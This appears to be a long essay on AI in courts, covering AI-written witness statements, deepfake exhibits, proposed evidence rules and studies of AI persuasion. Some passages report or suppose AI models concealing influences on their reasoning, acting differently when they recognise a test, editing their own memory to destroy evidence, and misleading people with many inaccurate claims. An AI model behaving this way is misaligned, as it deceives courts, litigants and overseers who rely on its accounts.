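Self-represented litigants would benefit most from free citation checking because they usually cannot pay for a commercial database. *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that Canada has a free national database, and quotes a Canadian tribunal that called verification "a simple search". If American courts raise penalties without providing a similar service, some people will have to choose between giving up AI and risking a fine for an error they had no good way to find.

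### A witness's own words

A witness statement, unlike a legal argument, is supposed to be evidence of what a person saw and remembers, and its wording is part of that evidence. Suppose the start-up's founder in the data dispute writes, "I think I looked in the folder that Thursday and it was empty." An AI system might turn this into "On 14 March I inspected the delivery folder and confirmed that no data had arrived." The founder may sign the new version in good faith, and the seller's lawyer then cannot tell from it that the date is a guess.

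If two employees give similar accounts, a judge will normally take that as a sign that both are accurate, because independent memories support each other. The similarity means much less if the same AI system polished both statements. Polishing a statement can even change what the witness remembers. The English judge George Leggatt warned of this in 2013, when it was usually lawyers who wrote and rewrote their witnesses' statements.

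New South Wales has the clearest rule. The NSW Supreme Court's *Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025) bars generative AI from producing the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references, which should reflect "a person's own knowledge, not AI-generated content". It also prohibits using AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence, and requires these documents to disclose that nobody used AI to generate them. The note allows AI for preparatory work, which presumably includes arranging old emails into a timeline. According to *'Not a substitute'* (Neilson, 2024), lawyers who break the rule risk contempt of court and exclusion of the evidence. The state's Local Court adopted the same note in January 2026.

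England and Wales may follow. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts there, set up a working group in January 2025 and consulted until 14 April 2026 on its paper *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). Under its proposals, AI should not generate, edit or rephrase any part of a witness statement, as Hill Dickinson's *CJC consultation on AI in litigation* (2026) explains. Transcription and spell-checking would need no declaration. For pleadings and written arguments, the group thinks lawyers' existing duties may be enough, the law firm Stephenson Harwood reports. The final report is expected later in 2026, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*, which describes a later update.

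The English review covers legal representatives, so it leaves out self-represented litigants who ask a chatbot to write their statements. The New South Wales ban is too broad, because it also burdens honest people who write badly or in a second language, though they could speak instead and submit a transcript.

Either rule is hard to enforce because the finished statement does not show who worded it, though the chat history might. R Street describes a New York ruling that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with a chatbot. If other courts agree, an opponent could ask to see how a witness's statement changed between drafts.

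### When a signature stops meaning anything

During the American foreclosure crisis, an employee of GMAC Mortgage signed as many as 10,000 documents a month, about one a minute in normal working hours. Many were affidavits in which he swore to loan details he had not checked. Courts accepted them until homeowners' lawyers questioned him under oath.

AI makes the same thing possible in any law office. The longest brief collected for *Who Checks the Citations?* had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations. At five minutes each, checking them would take over 83 hours. If courts enforced the duty strictly, nobody could file more than they had time to check, which would limit the volume of AI-written filings as well as their errors. But courts rarely ask how long a signer spent on a document.

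Time to review the work does not help a signer who cannot judge it. Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey, which found that even the strongest models sometimes concede points the client did not need to give up, drop good arguments, or rely on decisions that a court has set aside. These mistakes look like ordinary legal writing, so a self-represented litigant will rarely spot them, and a lawyer who doesn't know the subject may miss them too. For example, a lawyer can confirm that the sales figures in an AI-built estimate of lost profits match the accounts, but perhaps not that the method is sound. It would be more honest for the signer to state exactly what they checked, and for an expert to vouch for the rest.

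Punishment also fails to deter people with nothing to lose. A fine means little to someone who cannot pay it, and a self-represented litigant has no law licence to take away. The court can still dismiss the claim, but that will not matter to a stand-in who was paid to sign. Many self-represented litigants, though, do not know that chatbots invent cases. A warning and a free citation check on the court's filing page would help them more than a larger fine.

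### Could an AI party take an oath?

American evidence rules require witnesses to swear or affirm that they will testify truthfully, in a form designed to impress that duty on their conscience. An AI party could recite the words, but perjury requires a person to say something they do not believe, and there is not yet an accepted way to establish what an AI system believes. Even if that changed, the court would still need a punishment that the system cared about and that fell on the right copy.

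Companies, like AI systems, cannot swear oaths, so the law requires people to swear for them. An officer answers the other side's written questions under oath, and a person chosen by the company testifies to the information the company has. A named human could similarly swear that an AI party's logs are complete and unaltered. That person could swear to the system's reasons only by repeating the system's own explanation.

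Courts sometimes hear evidence without an oath. In English criminal trials, children under 14 give unsworn evidence, and the jury decides how much weight it deserves. A court could accept an AI party's account on the same basis, but jurors have much less experience of how AI systems go wrong than they have of children. The other side would therefore need some way to test the system itself.

### Questioning the signer

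The judges in *Fletcher* got the truth by asking specific questions, but asking in writing gave Hersh time to prepare evasive answers. A short oral examination would be harder to evade. The judge could pick a few authorities from a brief and ask the signer, with no phone or earpiece, what each case decided and how it supports the argument. AI coaching would not defeat the purpose, because a signer who had learned the cases well enough to answer would have done most of the work that signers certify they have done.

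Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and the signer has not read three of them. If the judge asks about five chosen at random, there is a 60 percent chance that they include at least one of the three. The questioning would take perhaps ten minutes, and the judge could do it at a hearing that would happen anyway.

The test would be unfair to nervous people without legal training, who may have a good claim but be unable to explain a precedent. Judges should instead ask them about the facts they have sworn to, and treat a poor answer as a reason to look further. If judges randomly questioned the signers of one brief in twenty, they would also expose only about 3 percent of briefs like this one, so they would do better to concentrate on lawyers who sign more pages in a week than anyone could read.

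## Testing machine-made exhibits and machine testimony

Questioning signers can reveal that they never checked an exhibit, but a signer who did check may still have been fooled. The court then has to test the exhibit itself, and the right test depends on what the exhibit is. In the data dispute, the seller might file a fake recording of the start-up's founder confirming that the data arrived, and the court would have to decide whether the recording is genuine. The start-up might openly submit an AI system's estimate of its lost profit. The source of the estimate is then undisputed, and the court has to decide whether the method works. The start-up's AI purchasing agent might also report that it opened the delivery folder on 14 March and found it empty. The court would have to decide both whether that report is genuine and whether the agent's method is reliable, and there may be no human who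 looked in the folder that day.

### How little it takes to authenticate a recording

Authentication means showing that an item of evidence is what its proponent says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the proponent to offer only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is genuine. Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, calls this a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026).

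The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording real. If the seller's manager testifies that the voice is the founder's, the judge will normally admit the recording, and the jury then decides whether to believe it. This keeps trials cheap because most exhibits are genuine and undisputed.

The standard is low even when long prison sentences are at stake. HaystackID's *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* describes an appeal by two defendants serving 22 and 27 years, who argued that a relative of the victim had deleted crucial footage from a video. A divided federal appeals court held that the circumstances surrounding the footage were enough to meet the "low bar".

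The law professor Rebecca Delfino proposed that judges, instead of juries, decide whether evidence is authentic, because early studies suggest that jurors cannot detect deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations). She told Law360 (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*) that the committee had dismissed her proposal "out of hand". The proposal would help only if judges were better than jurors at spotting fakes or had better evidence about them, and it would stop juries from deciding a question that can determine the outcome of a case.

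### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

Judge Victoria Kolakowski caught the best-known courtroom deepfake largely by looking at it. The plaintiffs in a California housing dispute, who represented themselves, had filed a video of a supposed witness to support a motion for summary judgment. According to CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts*, written with the National Center for State Courts, the witness's face barely moved, her mannerisms seemed to repeat, and the footage had strange cuts.

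In September 2025 Kolakowski found that the plaintiffs had intentionally submitted fabricated evidence. She struck out their complaint and dismissed the case with prejudice, which means they cannot bring it again. Matthewman recounts in *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* that Kolakowski also doubted some voicemail messages and other video testimony, but wrote that the court "does not have the time, funding, or technical expertise" to establish whether they were authentic. In November 2025 she refused the plaintiffs' request to reconsider, in which they argued that she had only suspected AI and had not proved it.

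Her method will not work for long. CivAI calls the original video incredibly primitive by current standards, and it made a much more convincing version with a popular consumer model.

Louisiana tries to stop fakes before they reach a judge. Its Act 250, in force since August 2025, requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before offering it. Lawyers risk punishment for contempt and professional discipline if they offer an exhibit that they should have known was false or artificially manipulated, without disclosing it. This rule goes further than the usual duty of candour because it also covers carelessness. It would give the seller's lawyer a good reason to ask for the phone that recorded the founder's call.

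But the Act covers only lawyers, so a similar law in California would not have applied to the *Mendones* plaintiffs. In February 2026, CivAI considered AI-made evidence a problem mainly in cases where people represent themselves, and knew of no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting such evidence. The Act is therefore most useful against clients who deceive their own lawyers.

### Fakes that nobody challenged

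In a federal case in Texas, an informant gave prosecutors fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, reports that neither the prosecution nor the defence noticed the fabrication. It came to light only through the informant's own prosecution. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), nobody has established that AI produced the material.

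Few federal judges have seen a dispute about deepfakes. In a January 2026 Federal Judicial Center survey described by Brinsa, 15 of 931 federal judges said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen this once. The survey counts challenges, so it includes false alarms and misses fakes that nobody challenged. It also leaves out state courts, which handle the family cases that a Virginia judge has called a hotbed of fabricated images.

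### The proposed deepfake rule

Furman's committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) that would raise the standard only when someone gives a reason to suspect AI. It has two steps:

1. The party challenging an exhibit must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that generative AI fabricated it, in whole or in part. Merely calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic.

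The founder in the data dispute might show that the phone company has no record of the call and that the seller refuses to hand over the original file. Testimony from the manager who recognised the voice would then usually not be enough, because a good fake can fool someone who knows the speaker. Even if the seller convinced the judge, the founder could still tell the jury that the recording was fake.

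It is unclear whether the founder's sworn denial would satisfy the first step. On a literal reading it might, because a reasonable person could believe the denial. If so, anyone willing to lie under oath could make a genuine recording harder to use. But if the denial is not enough, the victim of a technically perfect fake may have nothing else to offer, since the seller holds the file. A judge could order inspection of the file and the phone based on a sworn denial alone, but require something more before shifting the burden.

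In September the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge. It includes odd metadata (the file's record of when and how a device made it), inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, and the proponent's known use of AI tools. Brinsa observes that at most two of the eight items concern anything a person could see or hear in the exhibit. The draft also covers only generative AI, although a challenger may not know whether a forger used AI or ordinary editing software. It would not have helped in the Texas case, because nobody objected.

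The committee decided in May 2026 that the rule was not yet needed because courts had reported so few cases. It hopes to keep a finished draft ready to adopt "without delay". But amending a federal rule takes years, so even one with a finished draft could take effect long after courts need it.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

As fakes improve, people can more plausibly deny real evidence. Lawyers call this tactic the deepfake defence, and they call the wider benefit to dishonest people the liar's dividend. In 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not admit that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, partly on the ground that deepfakes often depict him. The judge called the argument deeply troubling and tentatively ordered Musk to testify about the statements.

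Courts have mostly rejected vague claims of fakery. A federal appeals court held in 2019 that a trial judge had rightly stopped a defendant from showing jurors how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. According to Internetcases (2026), the Iowa Supreme Court held that merely suggesting a video could be a deepfake does not keep it out of evidence. Furman cites another case in which a court threw out a judgment because a defence lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured.

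These rulings protect genuine recordings from unsupported challenges, but not from a challenger who has paid an expert to find something odd in the file. Ordinary phones and messaging apps compress and rename files, so the expert will often find something. A poor litigant with a real recording may be unable to pay another expert to explain it.

### How often people and detectors are wrong

A 2024 analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues combined 56 papers and found that people detect deepfakes with about 56 percent accuracy, which was not reliably better than guessing. In a 2025 experiment by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80 percent of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. People would probably do worse today, because the fakes have improved since.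 In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* described Farid, one of the best-known specialists in the field, as unsure of his own judgment.

Detection software does better, but not well enough to decide a case. Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on material that circulated online in 2024. The best commercial tools were right about roughly 78 percent of videos, 82 percent of images and 89 percent of audio recordings. Open-source detectors did far worse than they had on older test sets. CivAI warns that detectors tend to fail when the material has been altered in simple ways, such as with a filter, and often need recalibrating when a new generator appears.

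As with automatic citation checks, most warnings from routine screening for fake videos would be wrong. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 78 percent of both real and fake videos, and a court runs it on 1,000 videos, 20 of them fake. It would flag about 16 fakes and 216 genuine videos, so only 7 percent of its warnings would be correct. If the court used it only on videos that someone had given good reason to doubt, and half of those were fake, 78 percent of its warnings would be correct. Courts should therefore use a detector after someone has given good reason to doubt a video, and treat the result as one piece of evidence among several.

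### Following the file's history

On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from a panel of experts in Boston. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson of OpenAI did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in future, and that Devin Norder of Meta said people cannot tell the newest fakes from authentic media. Both have worked on systems for labelling AI content, so they have an interest in courts relying on labels, but the measurements are consistent with their claims.

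Provenance records attach a file's history to the file. The main standard, Content Credentials, uses a cryptographic signature to show which device or program made a file and what edits followed. A record can be strong evidence when present, but apps often strip it when someone uploads a file, most genuine files never had one, and a camera can validly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. Watermarks have similar gaps because, as Anderson said, each company runs its own system.

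The original device is usually more informative. An examiner with the phone that recorded the founder's call could compare the file with the phone's call history, storage records and backups, all of which a forger would have to alter consistently. Chain of custody records who held an item afterwards and when. A hash, a short code computed from a file, can show that nobody changed the file after a given date, but not that the file was genuine on that date.

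Records held by someone with no stake in the case are probably the best evidence. A skilled forger can make a seller's emails, invoices and logs agree with one another, but not with records held by the phone company and the cloud host. Even official records can be false, though. Judge Erica Yew of California imagines someone giving a county clerk a forged vehicle title, then obtaining a certified copy that courts would normally trust.

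Where these sources conflict, a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert and divide the cost between the parties. The cost would be reasonable in a $90,000 dispute but not in most evictions. State courts could employ a few shared examiners, which would have helped Kolakowski with the exhibits she had no means of checking.

These tests favour parties who keep good records. A company may have years of signed logs, while a tenant may have only a screenshot of a threatening message from a phone that has since broken. Judges should not treat missing provenance records as a sign of forgery unless the party could easily have kept them.

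### AI analysis without an expert

Rule 702 requires a human expert's testimony in federal court to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The rule also covers experts who use AI. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a judge excluded a declaration by a Stanford specialist in AI and misinformation because it cited articles that did not exist. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes how an expert in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit was similarly embarrassed in September 2026 after using ChatGPT to help write his report. Both cases involved a person whose work the other side could attack.

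Rule 702 applies less clearly when no expert testifies. The start-up's founder could testify that he typed in the sales figures and printed the AI system's estimate of lost profit, without knowing how the system reached that number. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". According to a memo discussed in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, this wording confuses authenticity with reliability.

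Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by holding machine output to the Rule 702 standard whenever the same output would be expert testimony if a witness gave it. In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Public comment ran until February 2026.

The American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because the existing expert rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). *Washington v. Puloka*, a murder case, partly supports this view. The state judge used ordinary evidence rules to exclude video that the defence had enhanced with AI, because forensic video specialists had not accepted the technique. But the defence had called an expert, and the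 gap is in cases where no expert testifies.

Matthewman objects that the rule would seem to encourage AI evidence with no witness to question. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) likewise argues that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems to be right about the law, but a rule that describes how to get such evidence admitted could still lead more lawyers to try. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association supported acting now because, they said, parties already offer AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

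Others disliked the drafting, and many thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much. One commenter, in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), wanted standards written for machines, so that judges would not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses".

The committee's May 2026 redraft addresses several of these points. It covers only AI, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as independent tests showing a low error rate. This would make junk analysis harder to introduce, but it would also make the start-up pay for an expert to support an estimate that might be sound. Published validation tests for widely used systems would reduce that cost if judges accepted them regularly,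 but the redraft discourages this by limiting such proof to exceptional circumstances.

Neither Rule 707 nor Rule 901(c) is in force. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. Guidance for judges is quicker to produce. The National Center for State Courts has issued short reference cards on AI evidence, and *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canada's judges received updated advice in October.

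### An AI system's own account

The purchasing agent's log may contain an entry from 14 March recording that the delivery folder held no files. A court can treat that entry much like a till receipt and ask whether the logging software worked. But if a lawyer asks the agent in November what it found, the model composes a new answer, which may be a plausible reconstruction rather than a report of what happened. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted hints in test questions and examined cases where the hints had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 percent of those cases. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a court would need evidence of that for the model in question.

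The usual ways of testing a witness work poorly on AI systems. An oath depends on a fear of punishment that an AI system may not have. Demeanour is a poor guide to honesty even in people, and an AI system can sound equally calm whether it is right or wrong. Losey points out that cross-examination tests a witness's perception, memory and bias, and an AI system has no human memory or senses to probe. A lawyer can still question an AI system, but it may agree with a leading question merely because of its phrasing, and give the opposite answer a minute later.

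Federal courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. Furman thinks this rule probably does not apply to AI output, since cross-examination could not fix the problem. The main rule against untested statements might therefore not keep out an AI system's account.

In *Machine Testimony*, a 2017 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, Roth argued that some machine outputs are claims whose truth depends on the machine's credibility, and that machines can have faults like those of a witness. A programmer can build in a falsehood, a sensor can misread, and an algorithm can rest on a bad assumption. Her substitutes for cross-examination include letting the opponent try different inputs on the machine before trial and disclosing its earlier outputs, which lawyers could examine as they do a witness's earlier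 statements. She also considered requiring corroboration for some machine evidence and questioning the people who designed the machine.

One of her examples shows why access matters. In a New York murder case, two DNA programs analysed the same sample. One result implicated the defendant and the other was inconclusive. A jury that saw only the first would have had no reason to doubt it. The judge excluded the incriminating result, and the defendant was acquitted in 2016.

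Losey proposes similar tests for current AI systems. The party offering the output would disclose the model version, settings, prompts and logs, and a named person would confirm that they belong together. At a replication hearing, the parties would rerun the prompts with small variations and check whether the answers kept the same meaning. Consistent answers can still be wrong, however, because a model with a wrong assumption can repeat the same error every time. A better test for the purchasing agent would run copies of its March setup on folders whose contents the examiner already knows.

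The number of runs also matters. If the agent misreports a folder in 5 percent of runs, and errors are independent, the chance that 20 runs show no error is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

Twenty runs without an error would be weak evidence that the error rate was below 5 percent, because a system with a 5 percent error rate would have about a 36 percent chance of completing all 20 correctly. With 60 runs, that chance falls to about 5 percent. For most software agents, 60 runs would cost little, but the developer may have withdrawn the model by the time of the trial. Parties therefore need to preserve the model, or at least its logs, when the dispute begins.

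### When the machine is a party

If the law let the agent sue in its own name, these tests would become more necessary and harder to run fairly. The agent would have a stake in the outcome and might control its own logs. It might also recognise a replication hearing as a test and answer more carefully than it did in March. The court would have to rely more on records that others made before the dispute, such as the cloud host's access logs.

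Access to the system would also expose the opponent's thinking, and the agent's memory might include discussions with its lawyer that privilege would normally protect. A neutral examiner could instead test a copy saved before the dispute began, if one exists. That copy would contain no litigation strategy and would be closer to the system that looked in the folder.

Federal rules normally limit a deposition to one day of seven hours. The seller could ask copies of the agent a million questions, searching for one wording that produced a damaging answer, and then present that answer as an admission. The judge could prevent this by approving the questions in advance and requiring the examiner to report every run. The agent could not test the seller's employees this way, so some limit on the number of runs would also be fair.

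An AI party that can edit its own memory can destroy evidence more easily than a person can. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Intent is already hard to prove when a company wipes a server, and would probably be harder to prove for an AI. For AI parties, a legislature could drop the intent requirement and let the presumption apply whenever the party controlled its stored state and failed to preserve it.

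## Persuasion of human judges and juries

Even when every exhibit is genuine, a judge or jury has to decide what the evidence means, and a good advocate can influence that decision. Persuadability is how much a decision changes with the advocate's skill when the facts and the law stay the same. If the seller in the data dispute would win with a brilliant lawyer and lose with an average one, the judge is highly persuadable, and one of those results must be wrong. In online text conversations, AI now persuades people better than champion debaters. The risk to courts depends on how much of that advantage carries over to working judges and deliberating juries, and no known experiment has compared AI with human advocates before either.

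### Good reasons and manipulation

A good reason supports a claim because it would be unavailable, or much weaker, if the claim were false, whereas manipulation works whether or not the claim is true. If the start-up shows that the seller's server sent an empty file, that is a good reason to believe the data never arrived. If the seller's lawyer tells jurors about the seller's sick child, the story helps just as much whether or not the seller delivered the data.

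Courts want persuasion by good reasons because it makes the better case more likely to win, whereas manipulation favours whichever side is better at it. But the same sentence can be a good reason or manipulation. A lawyer who says "The log records a completed transfer" gives a good reason if the log is reliable, but manipulates the judge if the lawyer knows that the software writes the same line after sending an empty file. The judge hears the same words either way and cannot see what the lawyer knows.

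Researchers can get around this by having the same persuader argue for true answers and false ones, then checking how much the truth matters.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test with 1,242 online participants. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Others tried to persuade them in a live chat and earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Whether the persuader had to promote the right or wrong answer was random. Half of the quiz takers who had a persuader got Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, instead of a human.

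Claude was better than human persuaders both at helping people answer the quiz correctly and at misleading them. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the answers right. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the figure rose to 82 percent with Claude and 78 percent with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, it fell to 55 percent with Claude and 62 percent with a human.

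Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than humans did, and its advantage was modestly larger when it argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers accepted its correct answers 89 percent of the time, against 85 percent for humans, and its wrong answers 46 percent of the time, against 35 percent. These percentages overstate the difference between the two cases, because quiz takers already agreed with most of the humans' correct answers, which left Claude little room to do better. A fairer comparison uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Claude raised the odds of agreement by 36 percent over the humans when it argued for the right answer, and by 54 percent when it argued for the wrong one. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall lead over the humans, though it did mislead people more often.

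### Many claims, some of them false

An early experiment suggested that AI persuades best when it knows its audience. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal information about the person they were debating (*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, 2024; journal version 2025). When GPT-4 had that information, the odds that people would agree with it more after the debate were 81.7 percent higher than with a human opponent, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 161 percent. At the 81.7 percent estimate, if a human would have increased agreement half the time, GPT-4 would have done so about 64 percent of the time. Without the information, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be due to chance.

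A much larger study found that personal information about people hardly helps AI persuade them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and rate their agreement on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added less than half a point on average. Extra training for persuasion raised some models' effect by as much as 51 percent. The most effective instruction told the model to provide facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as possible.

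The gain in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. Telling a model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracies were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

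Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against human experts in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. The gap remained after the debaters received about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, but it closed when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

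The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up. Each claim looks like a good reason, but using many claims to persuade is closer to manipulation if it works about as well when some are false, even if nobody intends to deceive.

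Other studies have reached similar conclusions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which older models had only matched. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models are more persuasive. But *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results vary widely between studies, largely because of context, and a courtroom differs greatly from an online survey.

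### From online conversations to courtrooms

Court rules weaken AI's main advantage, which is the volume of factual claims it can produce. The people in these experiments heard only one side and had nobody to check its facts. In a trial, lawyers may rely only on facts in evidence, the judge tells jurors that lawyers' arguments are not evidence, and the other side replies. Requiring an AI advocate to cite an exhibit for every claim makes it hard for the AI to invent any. In a large case, though, it could pick dozens of true but misleading details out of hundreds of thousands of documents, and the opponent would need time to put each one in context.

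In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question. When a quiz taker confidently saw through one of Claude's false arguments, later agreement with Claude fell from 73 to 61 percent. Agreement with human persuaders did not fall in this way. If jurors react as the quiz takers did, an opponent who exposes one false claim in reply could also make them doubt everything else the AI's user says.

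In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that talking with an AI changed people's views 41 to 52 percent more than reading a 200-word message from it. Jurors cannot talk back to a lawyer, and most of what a judge receives is written, so an AI-written closing speech or brief persuades less than a conversation with the AI would. But judges question lawyers at hearings, and a lawyer who gets good answers from AI within seconds may recover part of the advantage of conversation.

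Deliberation should help when one juror notices a flaw in a misleading speech and explains it to the rest, but it helps less when all twelve have missed the flaw. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), which used AI models to play jurors, found that their early impressions tended to last, but it did not simulate deliberation.

Legal training does not ensure that judges follow the strongest legal argument. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) recounts experiments in which professional judges and law students decided the same case, while researchers varied the precedents and how sympathetic the defendant was. The judges were more likely than the students to side with a sympathetic defendant, and precedent influenced them less. In a later experiment, judges again paid little attention to the law, but sympathy did not sway them either. The companion paper *Judge AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear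 whether following precedent more strictly makes someone a better judge. None of these experiments varied the advocate's skill, so they do not measure how easily an advocate can persuade a judge.

AI persuasion fades, but probably not fast enough to protect a litigant. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A jury usually votes within days or weeks of hearing the arguments, and the judgment remains in force even if jurors later change their minds.

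### When both sides have an AI advocate

Two equally good AI advocates might cancel each other out. Suppose that the start-up deserves to win the data dispute and that, with evenly matched lawyers, it has a 70 percent chance, or odds of 7 to 3. Suppose also that AI multiplies the odds of whoever uses it. These invented figures show what happens:

| AI's effect for the start-up | AI's effect for the seller | Start-up's odds | Start-up's chance |
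|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7 to 3 | 70% |
| Triples its odds | Triples its odds | 21 to 9 | 70% |
| None | Triples its odds | 7 to 9 | 44% |
| Doubles its odds | Quadruples its odds | 14 to 12 | 54% |

If AI helps both sides equally, the start-up's chance of winning stays the same, although both sides pay for AI and the judge has more to read. If only the seller has AI, the start-up goes from likely to win to likely to lose.

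The situation in the last row could arise because the seller has more money. *Closed AI Platform Delivers Fast Answers to Lawyers During Trial* (Zheng and Fraser, 2026) describes how Toshiba's American business and its law firm, White & Case, used a custom AI platform in a six-week jury trial. Lawyers and engineers had trained it on the case, including dozens of witnesses and thousands of pages of expert evidence. It could find a half-remembered exhibit within minutes and list contradictions in a witness's testimony. Zheng and Fraser worked on the case, so they have a reason to think well of the project, but their prediction that teams without AI will soon be at a disadvantage is plausible. A self-represented opponent with a public chatbot would have a weaker tool and, after the New York ruling that denied privilege to such conversations, less protection for what they type into it.

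The same row could arise with equal tools if the false side is easier to argue. The seller can point to the words "transfer complete" in a log, while the start-up has to explain why the software writes those words after sending nothing. Giving both sides the same AI system might therefore still help the seller more. It could instead help the start-up more, because AI is good at explaining technical matters clearly and the start-up has more to explain.

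The quiz gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If both sides replaced a paid human with Claude, and this improved the true side's odds by 36 percent and the false side's by 54 percent, the start-up's chance of winning would fall from 70 to about 67 percent. This is only an illustration, since the quiz takers never heard two persuaders argue with each other, but it suggests that unequal access to AI is a bigger danger than AI's ability to deceive.

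Confusion, however, favors the seller. Because the start-up has the burden of proof, the seller can win without a convincing story if it raises enough plausible complications to leave the judge unsure, and AI can produce them cheaply.

Equal access would also leave power with the companies that supply the models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers can decide which positions their systems will argue for. This matters most when the developer or one of its business partners is a party to the case.

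### The New York avatar and the Arizona video

Courts first encountered AI-generated speakers in two events in 2025. In New York, Jerome Dewald was representing himself in an appeal over an employment dispute. The judges had agreed to watch a video of his argument, which opened with an AI-generated avatar of a well-dressed young man. Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels stopped the video almost as soon as she realised the man was not real, according to the National Law Review's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Re-Shaping Litigation* (2025). Dewald later apologised and said he had hoped the avatar would speak without his own mumbling and stumbling.

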